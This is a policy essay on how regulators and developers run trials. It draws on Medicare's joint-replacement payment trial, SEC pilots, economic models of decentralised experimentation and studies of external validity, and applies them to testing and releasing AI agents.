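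The method the Budget Office used in 2010 implied that the centre would produce net savings of $2.8 billion over 2011–2020. The Office later estimated that the centre had instead raised federal spending by $5.4 billion, because it spent $7.9 billion running models that saved only about $2.6 billion on care. For 2021–2030, the old method implied savings of $77.5 billion, but the Office now expects the centre to raise spending by a further $1.3 billion.

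The Budget Office offers three explanations. Models qualified at a lower rate after the first two. Many models overlapped, sometimes within the same health system, and gave doctors and hospitals conflicting incentives. Nearly every model was voluntary, so providers could join when they expected to gain and leave when they lost.

These figures somewhat understate the centre's value. They leave out improvements in quality, and they count a failed test as only a cost, although it is useful to learn that a payment scheme doesn't save money before adopting it nationally. They may also miss savings from Medicare programmes that borrowed ideas from the centre's models. The $5.4 billion is only 0.1% of Medicare's net spending over the decade. Still, an experimental agency that lets participants choose whether to take part will often learn less than it should for the money it spends, as a trial of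 hip and knee replacements showed.

### The joint-replacement experiment

Medicare traditionally pays separately for an operation, the hospital stay and the care that follows. In April 2016 it began testing a "bundled" payment for hip and knee replacements, with a target price that covered everything from the operation to 90 days after discharge. A hospital whose patients cost less than the target could receive the difference as a bonus, within limits, and one whose patients cost more would eventually have to repay money.

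The centre divided 171 metropolitan areas into eight groups by population and past spending, then drew 67 areas at random from these groups, giving those with high spending a better chance of selection. Hospitals in the chosen areas had to take part, whether or not they expected to gain. The other 104 areas were the comparison group. Assigning whole areas made sense because hospitals in one city share nursing homes and rehabilitation clinics, so a change in one hospital could affect the others.

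In 2018, after a change of administration, Medicare kept the scheme compulsory only in the 34 areas with the highest past spending and let hospitals in the other half choose whether to stay. The change damaged the trial, but it gave economists an unusual opportunity to see which hospitals would stay voluntarily. They had already seen how each one behaved when the scheme was compulsory.

*Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) found that hospitals were more likely to stay in the scheme if their costs were already below the target, so that they could earn more without changing anything ("selection on levels"). Hospitals were also more likely to stay if they had changed their behaviour a lot while the scheme was compulsory ("selection on slopes").

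Three invented hospitals with a target price of $25,000 show why the difference matters:

| Hospital | Usual cost per patient | Cost under the scheme | Does it volunteer? | Effect on Medicare's spending if it takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $23,000 | $23,000 | Yes, for a $2,000 bonus | $2,000 more |
| B | $26,000 | $24,000 | Yes, for a $1,000 bonus | $1,000 less |
| C | $29,000 | $28,000 | No, it would owe $3,000 | $4,000 less |

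Hospital A volunteers because of its level and B because of its slope. If all three hospitals have to take part, Medicare saves $3,000 for one patient at each. If they can choose, C stays out and Medicare loses $1,000, because A's bonus exceeds the saving at B. Medicare also can't find out whether C would have cut its costs.

In the real scheme, Einav and colleagues estimated that voluntary participation led to wasteful payments to hospitals and left society worse off than the old payment system. They thought a better-designed voluntary scheme could avoid much of the waste. Medicare had similar problems with BPCI Advanced, another voluntary bundled-payment scheme. When it tightened the target prices in 2021, about a third of the participants left within a year, and by 2025 fewer than 10% remained.

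A voluntary AI trial would probably attract similar participants. Developers whose models already met the standard would join for the publicity, and those that could improve cheaply would also join. Developers with the most dangerous models and the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to stay away.

### Expansion after ten years

On 31 July 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced that most American hospitals will have to take part in an expanded version of its joint replacement bundled payment model from January 2028 (CMS, 2026). AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Finalizes Nationwide Expansion of Joint Replacement Bundled Payment Model* calls this the agency's first mandatory nationwide expansion of a bundled payment and reports the agency's claim that the original model saved Medicare more than $100 million while maintaining quality.

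The chief actuary's analysis is more cautious. Spitalnic (2026), in *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion*, estimates that the scheme in its later years lowered spending per patient by 3.4%, before bonuses and repayments, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The figure comes from the 34 expensive areas, where patients had cost 16% more than elsewhere before the trial. When the actuary's office reweighted the data to represent the whole country, the estimated saving fell to 1.6% (*p* = 0.47). That is far too uncertain to show that the scheme changes how typical hospitals behave.

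Spitalnic attributes the large *p*-value to the small number of participants with below-average spending. In 2018 Medicare made participation optional in the cheaper areas, so in 2026 it lacked much of the evidence it needed to judge how ordinary hospitals would respond.

Surgery had changed as well. In 2016 Medicare paid for these operations only if the patient was admitted to hospital. It dropped that condition for knees in 2018 and for hips in 2020, and by 2024 surgeons did 86% of knee replacements and 61% of hip replacements without admitting the patient. Patients who aren't admitted are less likely to qualify for a nursing home or rehabilitation clinic, where the scheme had saved most of its money. Costs fell by 10.8% in the trial hospitals during the experiment, but they also fell by 8.3% in the comparison group. The actuary expects little further saving from changes in care.

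The actuary certified the expansion anyway, mainly because Medicare subtracts a discount of up to 2% from each target price, depending on the hospital's quality of care. After allowing for limits on gains and losses, he expects the discount to save 0.6% even if no hospital changes anything. He also thinks the scheme is unlikely to raise the cost of care. The trial began as a test of whether bundled payments make care more efficient, but the law requires him to certify only that spending won't increase, and his estimates meet that standard.

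### What the agencies could do that companies could not

No exchange could have run the fee pilot alone. If it had stopped paying rebates on 730 stocks, brokers could have sent those orders to a competitor, and the trial would mostly have measured how quickly the exchange lost business. The SEC could change the rule at every exchange at once. Similarly, if Alder required human approval for every code change at half its customers, many of them might switch to a less strict agent. A regulator could impose the requirement on randomly chosen customers of every developer and compare the number of security flaws with and without it.

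A regulator running a trial of frontier AI would have to randomise customers, industries or regions, because there are too few frontier developers to divide into groups. The SEC had thousands of stocks to randomise and Medicare had 171 metropolitan areas, but only six companies signed the White House's September accord.

The agencies also published data or evaluations that outsiders could check. The public learned about the shifting market makers and the self-selecting hospitals from researchers who had no part in running the experiments.

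Political pressure limited both agencies' experiments. Companies lobbied to keep their shares out of the fee pilot, and a new administration excused half the hospital areas from a trial partway through. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, notes that the first Trump administration also cancelled Innovation Center projects that the Budget Office had expected to save money. A central authority can compel everyone to take part, but a single political decision can weaken or end the whole experiment.

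The agencies' speed varied a great deal:

| Experiment | Who got the new rule | Start | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-selling pilot | A third of the Russell 3000 stocks | May 2005 | July 2007 | Repeal for all stocks |
| Tick Size Pilot | 1,200 smaller companies | October 2016 | September 2018 | Return to the old tick |
| Transaction fee pilot | 1,460 stocks, in the plan | Trading rules never took effect | June 2020, by a court | Lower cap for the whole market, adopted in 2024 |
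| Joint-replacement trial | Hospitals in 67 of 171 areas | April 2016 | July 2026 | Compulsory for most hospitals from 2028 |

The short-selling pilot took a little over two years because spreads and price swings can be measured every day, and the SEC had said in advance what decision the results would inform. The joint-replacement trial had to follow each patient for 90 days, and its hospitals, prices and surgical methods all changed during the trial. Even a trial as fast as the short-selling pilot would be too slow for deciding whether to release the next version of an AI model, since OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. It would be fast enough for testing a rule that outlasts particular models, such as requiring agents to get human approval before they change important software.

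## Who learns more from trials, one authority or many developers?

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI agents should need human approval before they change important software. A regulator could impose that rule on randomly chosen customers of every developer, or each developer could try its own version of the rule and learn from the others. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades, mostly with states, health authorities and competing firms in mind. Their models don't settle the question for AI, but they help identify what each side has to assume.

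### The case for many developers

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that scientific experts know general rules but not "the particular circumstances of time and place". Only the people on the spot know those, and their knowledge is useful only if they make the decisions that depend on it. For example, a national testing office would probably never think to ask when Alder's hospital customers back up their databases. Alder's support staff might know that many do so only on Sundays, so an agent that deletes a database on a Saturday does far more damage than one that deletes it on a Monday.

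Independent developers also try different things. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) cites a computational study by Kollman, Miller and Page in which many parallel searches beat one centralised search on problems of moderate complexity. If one developer looks for dangers by hiring hackers and another by reading customers' complaints, they will probably find different dangers.

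Having developers run the trials would also be faster. Suppose five developers each have a release to trial every eight weeks. They need about 32 trials a year, but an office that can run two eight-week trials at a time completes 13. The other 19 releases would have to wait or go ahead without a trial.

Finally, a single authority's mistake can affect everyone. If Alder sets its threshold for password leaks too low, its customers suffer but can move to a competitor, which they could not do if a national authority made the same mistake. A single authority also gives politicians one place to apply pressure, whether to hold back a company they dislike or to wave through one they favour.

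Many of these arguments appear in older debates about federalism. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". His words about risk matter a great deal for AI. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) reports that people have since used his remark in the Supreme Court to defend letting states decide on issues such as physician-assisted suicide and medical marijuana.

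### The case for one authority

The people who decide whether to open Alder's gate work for the company that profits if it opens. An authority has no product to sell, and it can require reluctant developers to take part. Medicare's experience with voluntary schemes suggests that those who stay out are often the ones a trial most needs.

An authority can also require all developers to count incidents the same way. If Alder records a leak whenever a password reaches an outsider, and a competitor records one only when somebody uses the password, nobody can compare their rates or combine their results.

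Pooling results is very useful when harms are rare. Suppose five developers each see one unexplained leak in a stage where bad luck alone would produce an average of 0.2 leaks per developer. Each developer has an 18% chance of seeing at least one leak through bad luck, so each may reasonably dismiss it. But five or more leaks across all five developers would happen through bad luck only about once in 270 such stages. Someone who saw all the results would conclude that the developers probably had a common problem.

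The last argument concerns people outside the trial, whose losses an authority can count in full even if a developer would not.

An authority could get some of these benefits by letting developers run the trials but requiring them to use common definitions and report promptly. Independence is harder to obtain that way, because someone without a stake in the product still has to judge the results.

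### Free-riding on other firms' trials

Suppose a trial costs 3 and its result is worth 1 to each of five firms. A firm that paid for the trial alone would lose 2, so none of them runs it, even though the five together would gain 2. An authority could charge each firm 0.6, run the trial and leave every firm 0.4 better off. The firms could agree to split the cost themselves, but each would prefer to stay out and let the other four pay 0.75 each.

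Economists study this problem with "bandit" models, named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly between a safe machine with a known payout and a risky one that may be better or worse. Playing the risky machine may mean a lower payout in the short run, but it provides information. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the problem to many players who learn from one another. Information then becomes a public good, so each player is tempted to let the others take the risk. They also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player may experiment more today because good results will bring the others in sooner, and he will then learn from them.

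Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities in different places that must divide their patients between an old drug and a new one. The new drug either works very well or is useless, and the first success reveals that it works. As long as no success arrives, everyone becomes more pessimistic. If *N* authorities cooperate, they should keep testing until the probability that the drug works falls to

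*p*<sub>N</sub> = μ*s* / [(μ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*]

*s* is the payoff from the old drug, and *g* is the payoff from the new drug if it works. μ is the authorities' discount rate divided by the rate at which successes arrive.

If the new drug, when it works, is twice as good as the old one and μ equals 1, the formula reduces to 1/(*N* + 2). Five cooperating authorities should then continue until the probability falls to one in seven. But if each acts for itself and they all behave alike, they stop at one in three, as a single authority with no neighbours would. The encouragement effect also disappears, because after the first success the authorities have nothing left to learn from each other.

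If the authorities start out thinking that the drug has an even chance of working, the five that act separately will abandon a good drug half the time, compared with one time in six for the five that cooperate.

Later work makes free-riding look less inevitable. Keller and colleagues mostly assume that each player reacts only to the current odds, not to whether the others have done their share. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner et al., 2019) relaxes that assumption and finds that players can sustain an efficient amount of experimentation, at least when part of their payoff arrives as a continuous noisy stream. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) studies innovators who build on one another's discoveries. In that model, shared knowledge speeds up everyone's progress, which gives them a reason to explore more and can offset much of the free-riding.

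Developers should not necessarily share everything. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who learn from their neighbours in a network. It finds that total information falls as the network becomes denser, because people who can watch others run fewer experiments of their own. Welfare is highest at an intermediate density, where people still make discoveries and the discoveries still spread. If an authority forced Alder to publish every result immediately without helping to pay for the trials, there might be fewer trials and so fewer results to share.

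These models also need adjusting before they apply to AI. In all of them, people experiment simply by using the risky option, so free-riding leads them to use it too little. AI developers earn money from deployment and show no sign of needing encouragement to deploy. But they have little reason to pay for what turns a deployment into a trial, such as a comparison group that has to wait or six months of checks on finished code. The developers' own accounts of their releases include no controlled trials, which fits this explanation, although haste would explain it too. So free-riding is a good reason to pay for measurement jointly, but not for a government to promote wider use.

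### Trials that nobody else can copy

Even developers that run many trials may run the wrong ones. Callander and Harstad study which policies independent governments choose to test when each can copy the other's successes. Their argument applies equally to two companies.

Suppose Alder sells mostly to banks and wants a strict rule for human approval, while a competitor called Birch sells to start-ups and wants a looser one. Each picks a rule and decides whether to pay for a trial that might make that rule work well. Afterwards each can use its own rule or copy the other's. A rule that works is worth 1, and a trial costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. A company also loses the square of the distance between the rule it uses and its ideal rule.

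If Birch is running a trial, Alder will run one too only if

*p*²*D* + *p*(1 − *p*) ≥ *k*

where *D* is the extra loss to Alder from using Birch's rule instead of its own. The first term covers the case in which both trials succeed, when Alder's own success saves it from having to live with Birch's rule. The second covers the case in which only Alder's trial succeeds and it gains a working rule that it would otherwise not have had.

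In Callander and Harstad's numerical example, *p* = 1/3 and *k* = 1/4, so *D* must be at least 0.25. If the companies' ideal rules are 0.3 apart and each tests its ideal, *D* is only 0.09. Alder would therefore skip its trial and wait for Birch's result. Birch can prevent this by testing a rule so loose that Alder would not want to copy it. Alder has the same reason to test a rule that is too strict for Birch. Each moves away from its ideal just far enough to keep the other experimenting.

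| Arrangement | Distance between the rules tested | Expected gain for each company |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan for both together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each company decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| An authority later imposes one of the two rules on both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

In the best plan, the companies' rules are more alike than the rules they would ideally choose, because each company can then more easily use what works for the other. Left alone, the companies choose rules that are further apart than their ideals.

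The authority in the last row does not choose or run the trials. After they end, it imposes one rule on everyone, preferring a rule that worked and otherwise the one closer to the middle of public opinion. The design deliberately accepts some waste at that point, because a company may have to give up a good rule of its own. But expecting a single rule to be imposed turns the trials into a tournament. A company that runs no trial risks having to adopt the other's failed rule, so it has a stronger reason to run one, and neither company has to go to such extremes to discourage copying.

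Callander told Stanford GSB (2015) that central guidance is "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation". The paper's conclusion is more qualified. In its numerical example, the authority helps only if the ideals are less than about 0.35 apart. With *n* participants, independence is always better once *n* is at least 1/*p*, because somebody's trial will then usually succeed and the tournament no longer serves a purpose. For the six companies that signed the White House accord, independence would be better if each trial had at least a one in six chance of success. If companies that copy a success pay the right price to the one that achieved it, independent companies reach the best plan without an authority.

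In the basic model, a government doesn't mind if its neighbour copies it, but Birch would mind if Alder used Birch's results to win its customers, and might keep them secret. There is no evidence that AI developers choose odd trials to stop others from relying on the results. They have more ordinary reasons to run trials that are hard to compare, such as different products and customers. The remedy would be similar whatever the cause, because an authority could ask every developer to include one question in common.

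### Five testers and five releases

Suppose five testers examine a system for the same hazard, and each has a 40% chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 92%.

Many developers learn more from trials than one authority does only if they share what they find. Suppose five developers each have a system with the same fault, each has a 40% chance of finding it, and each repairs only what its own staff discover. The chance that all five repair it is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, at least one system is released with the fault, and usually another developer knew about it.

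The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful when everyone uses the same public benchmarks and the models are similar. If the five testers' results were identical half the time and independent the other half, they would find the hazard 66% of the time. Common measures can therefore make a hazard easier to miss. An authority should standardise how developers count a leak, so that it can add up the results, but not how they look for one.

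One authority could get the same 92% as five companies by hiring five teams and telling them to use different methods. But a government office with a fixed budget and an approved test may not want to pay for four others.

Having more developers decide independently is much less desirable when the decision is whether to release a model. Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. This problem arises even if every developer cares only about the common good, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it the *unilateralist's curse* and propose a principle of conformity that would discourage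 people from acting alone in such cases. OpenAI faced a mild version of the problem in 2019, when other groups released models larger than GPT-2 while it was still withholding the full version.

Requiring developers to agree before anyone releases a model produces the opposite mistake of holding back safe models. The table assumes that each of the five developers misjudges 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

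| Who can decide on release | A dangerous model gets out | A safe model stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 41% |
| A single authority that is also wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

A majority vote would be excellent here if the errors were independent. But if all five relied on the same flawed test, every row would be 10%.

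A vote is also a bad way to find a hazard. If each of five testers has a 40% chance of spotting it, a majority will spot it only 32% of the time. The testers who found it should show the others their evidence before anyone votes, because a majority that has seen, for example, a working attack on a hospital's network would find it hard to dismiss as a false alarm.

### An authority that can only say no

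*Asymptotically Efficient Distributed Experimentation* (Lobel, Mani and Reed, 2025) studies an authority that sees everyone's results but whose only power is to withdraw an option permanently.

One of their examples is America's Right to Try Act, which lets patients with life-threatening conditions take drugs that have passed only Phase 1. A doctor should give each patient whatever seems best for that patient, so he can't experiment for the benefit of future patients. In the model, he also sees only his own results. He soon settles on one drug, which may not be the best, and the patients' total loss grows in proportion to time.

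The authority calculates a range for each drug that almost certainly contains its true average benefit, and the range narrows as results come in. When the top of one drug's range falls below the bottom of another's, the authority withdraws the worse drug. It compares each drug with the highest lower limit it has seen so far, so the standard never falls. Doctors who were using the withdrawn drug must then choose another, which creates new experiments without the authority ordering anyone to run them.

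With *J* drugs, *I* doctors and *T* periods, the total loss under this policy grows roughly like *J* log(*IT*). An authority that controlled every prescription could not make it grow more slowly. This result holds only if there are at least 12 log *T* doctors and no two drugs are equally good.

Lobel and colleagues also prove that with a single doctor, the authority's best policy is to withdraw nothing, because the drug he prefers is probably the best one and withdrawing it would do more harm than good. If the number of doctors grows more slowly than log *T*, no policy of withdrawals achieves the slow rate of loss. The policy also matches central control only in how fast the loss grows. The loss itself could be far larger, because its upper limit contains the term 576*J*/Δ², where Δ is half the smallest gap between any two drugs.

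For 1,000 periods, 12 log *T* is about 83. The factor of 12 comes from the proof and a smaller factor might be enough, but five or six AI developers seem far too few. There are enough hospitals or software firms. An authority could let them choose among agents and approval rules, collect the results, and withdraw the combinations that were clearly worse. That would be much less intrusive than assigning agents by lottery, but the evidence would be weaker, because hospitals that choose the same agent may also be alike in other ways.

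Developers may be able to do without the authority. *Asymptotic Optimality for Decentralised Bandits* (2021) proves that a large number of cooperating agents can match the best long-run rate achievable with full communication, even if they tell one another only which option they favour and not what results they got. Sharing so little would suit companies with secrets to protect. But the agents in the proof are computer programs that report honestly, whereas Birch might recommend an approval rule it had found useless.

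### Many teams and one threshold

Companies that run thousands of A/B tests face the same question internally when they choose whether each team or someone above it decides which changes to keep. *Organizational decision-making and the returns to experimentation* (Hall and Hasan, 2022) models this choice. In the model, companies benefit least from experiments if they decide centrally and rely too much on the opinions of other teams, or if they leave everything to each team. They grow with less risk of a bad failure if they leave most decisions to the teams but have a single authority set consistent thresholds for adopting a change.

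Microsoft used a rule like this in its employee rings, where every feature had the same limit on lost reliability. Similarly, Alder and Birch would run their own AI trials, while one body set the leak rate above which either must stop. Alder could still use what it knows about hospital backups, and an unusually optimistic manager at Birch could not set a looser standard than everyone else's.

This result is about a single organisation. A manager there who manipulates a test to get under the threshold is cheating his employer, who can inspect the data and dismiss him. If a manager at Birch did the same to get under a threshold shared with competing companies, Birch's owners might be pleased. A shared threshold therefore needs someone outside the companies to check the measurements.

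An authority also needs somewhere to run small trials. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005) compare organisations made up of self-contained divisions with ones that divide the work by speciality. The main advantage of self-contained divisions is that the organisation can choose whether to try a change in one division or introduce it everywhere, but it gains less from specialisation and has more trouble keeping the divisions compatible. Likewise, a regulator could more easily test an approval rule in one region if the software firms there did not depend on code from other regions.

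### When the harm spreads

Brandeis thought a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Nearly all of these models similarly assume that when a trial fails, the participant loses money or gets a worse product, and everyone else either learns from the failure or ignores it.

Whether that is true matters a great deal. Suppose the same five developers each wrongly release a dangerous model 10% of the time, and each has a fifth of all users. If a bad model harms only its own developer's users, then on average 10% of users are harmed. A single authority that decides for all five and is wrong 10% of the time harms the same share on average, but each of its mistakes harms everyone at once. Five independent developers would harm everyone at once only once in 100,000 times. The case for many developers is strong here, because most people escape each mistake and can learn from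 it.

A single release might be enough to harm everyone, for example if a developer published the weights of a model that let criminals break into hospitals. In that case, the risk to everyone is 41% with five independent developers and 10% with the authority. Each additional developer raises the risk further, and customers who chose a cautious developer are no safer than the rest.

Bandit models have a related weakness. In Keller and colleagues' model, a useless drug does patients no harm beyond leaving them without a benefit. An efficient experimenter keeps returning to options that look poor, in case their early results were unlucky. Lobel and colleagues show that, even under full central control, an experimenter with *T* periods must use the second-best option for at least about 2 log *T*/*d*² of them, where *d* is its distance from the best. For *T* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.5, that is about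 55 periods. Such repeated trials are a sensible way to compare two approval rules, but would be a dangerous way to find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

The options in these models also stay the same, whereas AI developers keep replacing their systems. An authority that took a year to decide between two agents might find that neither was still on sale. Lobel and colleagues list changing options as a subject for future work.

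The central planners in these models are idealised too. Lobel's planner sees every result and aims for the best total outcome. A real authority may have few staff, incomplete data and pressure from ministers. If it also keeps its findings secret, as the White House has done with its testing framework, developers will go on repeating tests that others have already done.

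## Do trial results hold beyond the place where they were found?

Developers that share every result still have to judge how far each one applies. Suppose Alder's lottery among 800 firms shows that the agent adds 3 security flaws per 1,000 code changes. The lottery makes this a sound estimate for those firms in those eight weeks. Its external validity depends on whether it also holds for the firms that will use the agent after general release. There are several reasons why it might not:

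- The firms that applied may differ from the ones that didn't.
- People may try harder during the trial. Alder's engineers can answer 400 firms' questions within the hour, but not a million customers'.
- Inside each firm, the keenest programmers may use the agent first and the others only later.
- The agent, its tools or the attackers may change after the trial.
- Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the agent, like the subtle flaw that lets one attacker into half the world's software firms.

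A bigger trial does not correct for the wrong choice of firms. Let *E* be the agent's effect at a firm and *P* the probability that the firm joins the trial. Then

average effect among firms that join − average effect among all firms = Cov(*E*, *P*) / average of *P*

The covariance, Cov(*E*, *P*), is negative if firms where the effect is larger are less likely to join. Suppose half of all software firms review code carefully, and the agent adds 1 flaw per 1,000 changes at those firms and 9 at the careless ones. The average for all firms is then 5. If 30% of the careful firms apply but only 10% of the careless ones do, the applicants' average is 3. Dividing the covariance, −0.4, by the average of *P*, 0.2, gives the difference of −2 between the two averages. With 8,000 applicants, Alder would measure the applicants' average more precisely, but the average relevant to general release would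 still be 5.

### The first customers for an energy-saving letter

The American company Opower works with electricity utilities to send households letters that compare their energy use with that of 100 neighbours and suggest ways to save. Leaving a random group off the mailing list is easy, so nearly every utility ran the programme as a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, to check how well the early ones predicted the results of the later ones.

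In the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households around the country, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used household details such as income, house size and type of heating to predict the average effect in the next 101 trials. The actual effect was 1.26%. His two methods overestimated it by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, an error worth $560–920 million in the first year of a nationwide programme. More of the later households had electric heating, and such households save more, so the method with the larger error raised the forecast above 1.7%. This made the forecast worse, because the actual effect was lower.

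Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities and ran the early trials with the first ten that agreed, so nobody had picked the sites to inflate the results. Utilities in rich, environmentally minded areas were more likely to agree, and their customers responded more to the letters. Most investor-owned utilities waited until the programme had been shown to work, and their customers responded less. Utilities also tended to start with the households that used the most electricity, so each new group they added saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained less than a third of the decline in savings over time.

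Alder found its preview partners in much the same way. If five independent developers all start with keen customers, their results may agree and all be too favourable. A central authority could choose its sites at random, but if it asks for volunteers, as Medicare usually did, it will have the same problem.

Allcott doesn't criticise the utilities, since starting with the most responsive customers is sensible. He also warns that this bias is no reason to give up randomised trials. In his data, a trial result from another site gave a better estimate than a study of the site itself without a proper comparison group.

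### Missing trials

A *nudge* is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter about a vaccination or a tax bill. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

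Nudges have smaller effects when governments use them on a large scale than in published studies. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of this gap. They attribute most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves, which leaves little to be explained by the larger scale.

An invented example shows how small samples can exaggerate an effect so much. Suppose every nudge really raises the share by 1.4 points, and journals publish a trial only if it finds a statistically significant gain:

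| Standard error of a trial (typical chance error) | Smallest significant gain | Share of trials published | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5.9 points | 7% | 7.2 points |
| 1 point | 2.0 points | 29% | 2.6 points |
| 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 94% | 1.5 points |

In the first row, each published trial may be perfectly honest, yet their average is five times the truth.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) adds two other reasons why effects shrink. Nudges work less well on people with little motivation, and they look weaker when researchers measure outcomes broadly enough to notice people replacing one activity with another. Alder should therefore count security flaws in all of a firm's code, because Alder's agent might improve the code it touches while engineers neglect the rest.

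DellaVigna and Linos could make their comparison because the two units had kept complete records. A central authority could keep such records of AI trials, but so could independent developers if they agreed to deposit every result in one place. Without that agreement, the results they made public would probably be selective, like those in the journals, and the missing trials would include those in which an agent did harm.

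### One programme in many places

Even with a complete record, trial results may not hold elsewhere, because the same programme can work well in one place and badly in another. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) studied this in international development, where governments and charities have often tried similar programmes in different countries. Vivalt reviewed 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, according to *Generalisability*, Collins's chapter in a guide to trial design.

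The effects varied a great deal. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt controlled for study size. Differences in the studies' characteristics accounted for an appreciable part of the variation.

On her website, Vivalt recommends judging how well results generalise by τ², the variation in true effects between studies after removing chance error. Opower's trials can serve as an example. Their results had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, and the average standard error was 0.18, so

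τ² ≈ 0.45² − 0.18² ≈ 0.17

and τ is about 0.41 points. The average saving across all 111 trials was 1.31%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the effect at a similar new site could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1%. Adding households at the existing sites would hardly narrow that range.

An authority that wants to know what an agent will do in a typical hospital therefore needs trials in many hospitals more than it needs one enormous trial. Trials run by independent developers vary without anyone having to plan it. But if each developer tests a different agent on different customers with different measures, nobody can tell which difference caused the results to vary. Vivalt's finding about governments is also a reason to be careful with developers' results, because ordinary public employees may get less out of an agent than the developer's specialists did.

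### China's policy pilots

China's ministries commonly try a policy at a few "experimentation points" before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020 (*Policy Experimentation in China*, 2021). About 54% of the policies later became national policy.

In 80.7% of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places without the policy, although the government's planning commission says sites should be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' careers and connections. Local leaders were more likely to be promoted after taking part in a successful experiment, but not after a failed one, and leaders with better career prospects took part more often. When a new minister took office, provinces where he had once worked got 28.8% more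 of the ministry's experiments.

Local leaders also tried to make the experiments succeed. During a trial, local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area involved. Other places did not increase their spending when the policy became national.

Wang and Yang tested whether the central government accounted for such advantages by looking at chance changes unrelated to the policy. If a test county's income from land doubled because of its terrain and changes in interest rates, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The arrival of a more ambitious local leader during the trial also made this more likely. Officials were apparently crediting the policy with results that came from extra money and effort. Once policies went national, their effects on local growth were 74% smaller than in the trials.

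That last figure is a rough average, and growth is a poor measure of success for many policies. Selection is also not always this bad. Wang and Yang cite other research that found little of it in two research networks' experiments on small loans and cash payments. The version in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang, 2025) keeps their three main findings.

One experiment shows the value of extending trials to less promising places. From 2003, the government let some counties bypass the city government and deal directly with their province on financial matters. The first counties to try this were relatively rich, and richer counties benefited, so an evaluation after two years would have made the reform look much better than it was. Poorer counties did worse under it. The government tried the reform in more than 1,100 counties over about a decade, then ended the experiment without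 extending it to the whole country. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no overall effect on growth, because the losses would have cancelled out the gains.

A central authority may not choose neutral trial sites. In China, the sites that the central government assigned were more representative than those that volunteered, but ministers still favoured provinces they knew. An AI authority might similarly favour a region or company that its minister wanted to succeed. Tighter central control can also leave policies less adapted to local conditions. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) find that this happened when China turned towards central control after 2013, often at a real economic cost.

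### Expert partners and changing models

AI developers choose early partners partly for their skill and trustworthiness, which makes a preview safer but less representative. Similarly, in the 1990s, two large medical trials of an operation on a hardened artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons with low patient death rates. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but according to research that Allcott describes, death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals.

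A small water company may use Claude Mythos Preview to find as many software flaws as Project Glasswing's expert first partners did, but have nobody who can fix them safely. Vetting also keeps most people who would misuse a system out of a preview. Preview results will therefore probably overstate the benefits for ordinary users and understate the harm from malicious ones.

The system itself may have changed by the time the results appear. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, counted 741 trials involving AI in the main registry for economics. The trials were planned to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading developers to release more than three generations of models.

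Changes to a model or its use can still affect shorter trials. One of Paskov's interviewees found that a model can change while keeping the same name. A trial of GPT-5.2's "extended" setting in January 2026, when OpenAI accidentally changed it, would have mixed results from two rather different products. New tools or greater autonomy, as with Astra's always-on agents, can also make a result out of date.

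Like Paskov's interviewees, CGD worries that the comparison group may use AI anyway. Suppose Alder's agent cuts repair times from ten days to eight, but half of the waiting firms adopt a competitor's agent that is just as good. The waiting firms' average falls to nine days, so the trial shows a gain of one day instead of two. One day is the right estimate for a firm that can already buy the competitor's agent, but it understates the effect of using an AI agent compared with using none.

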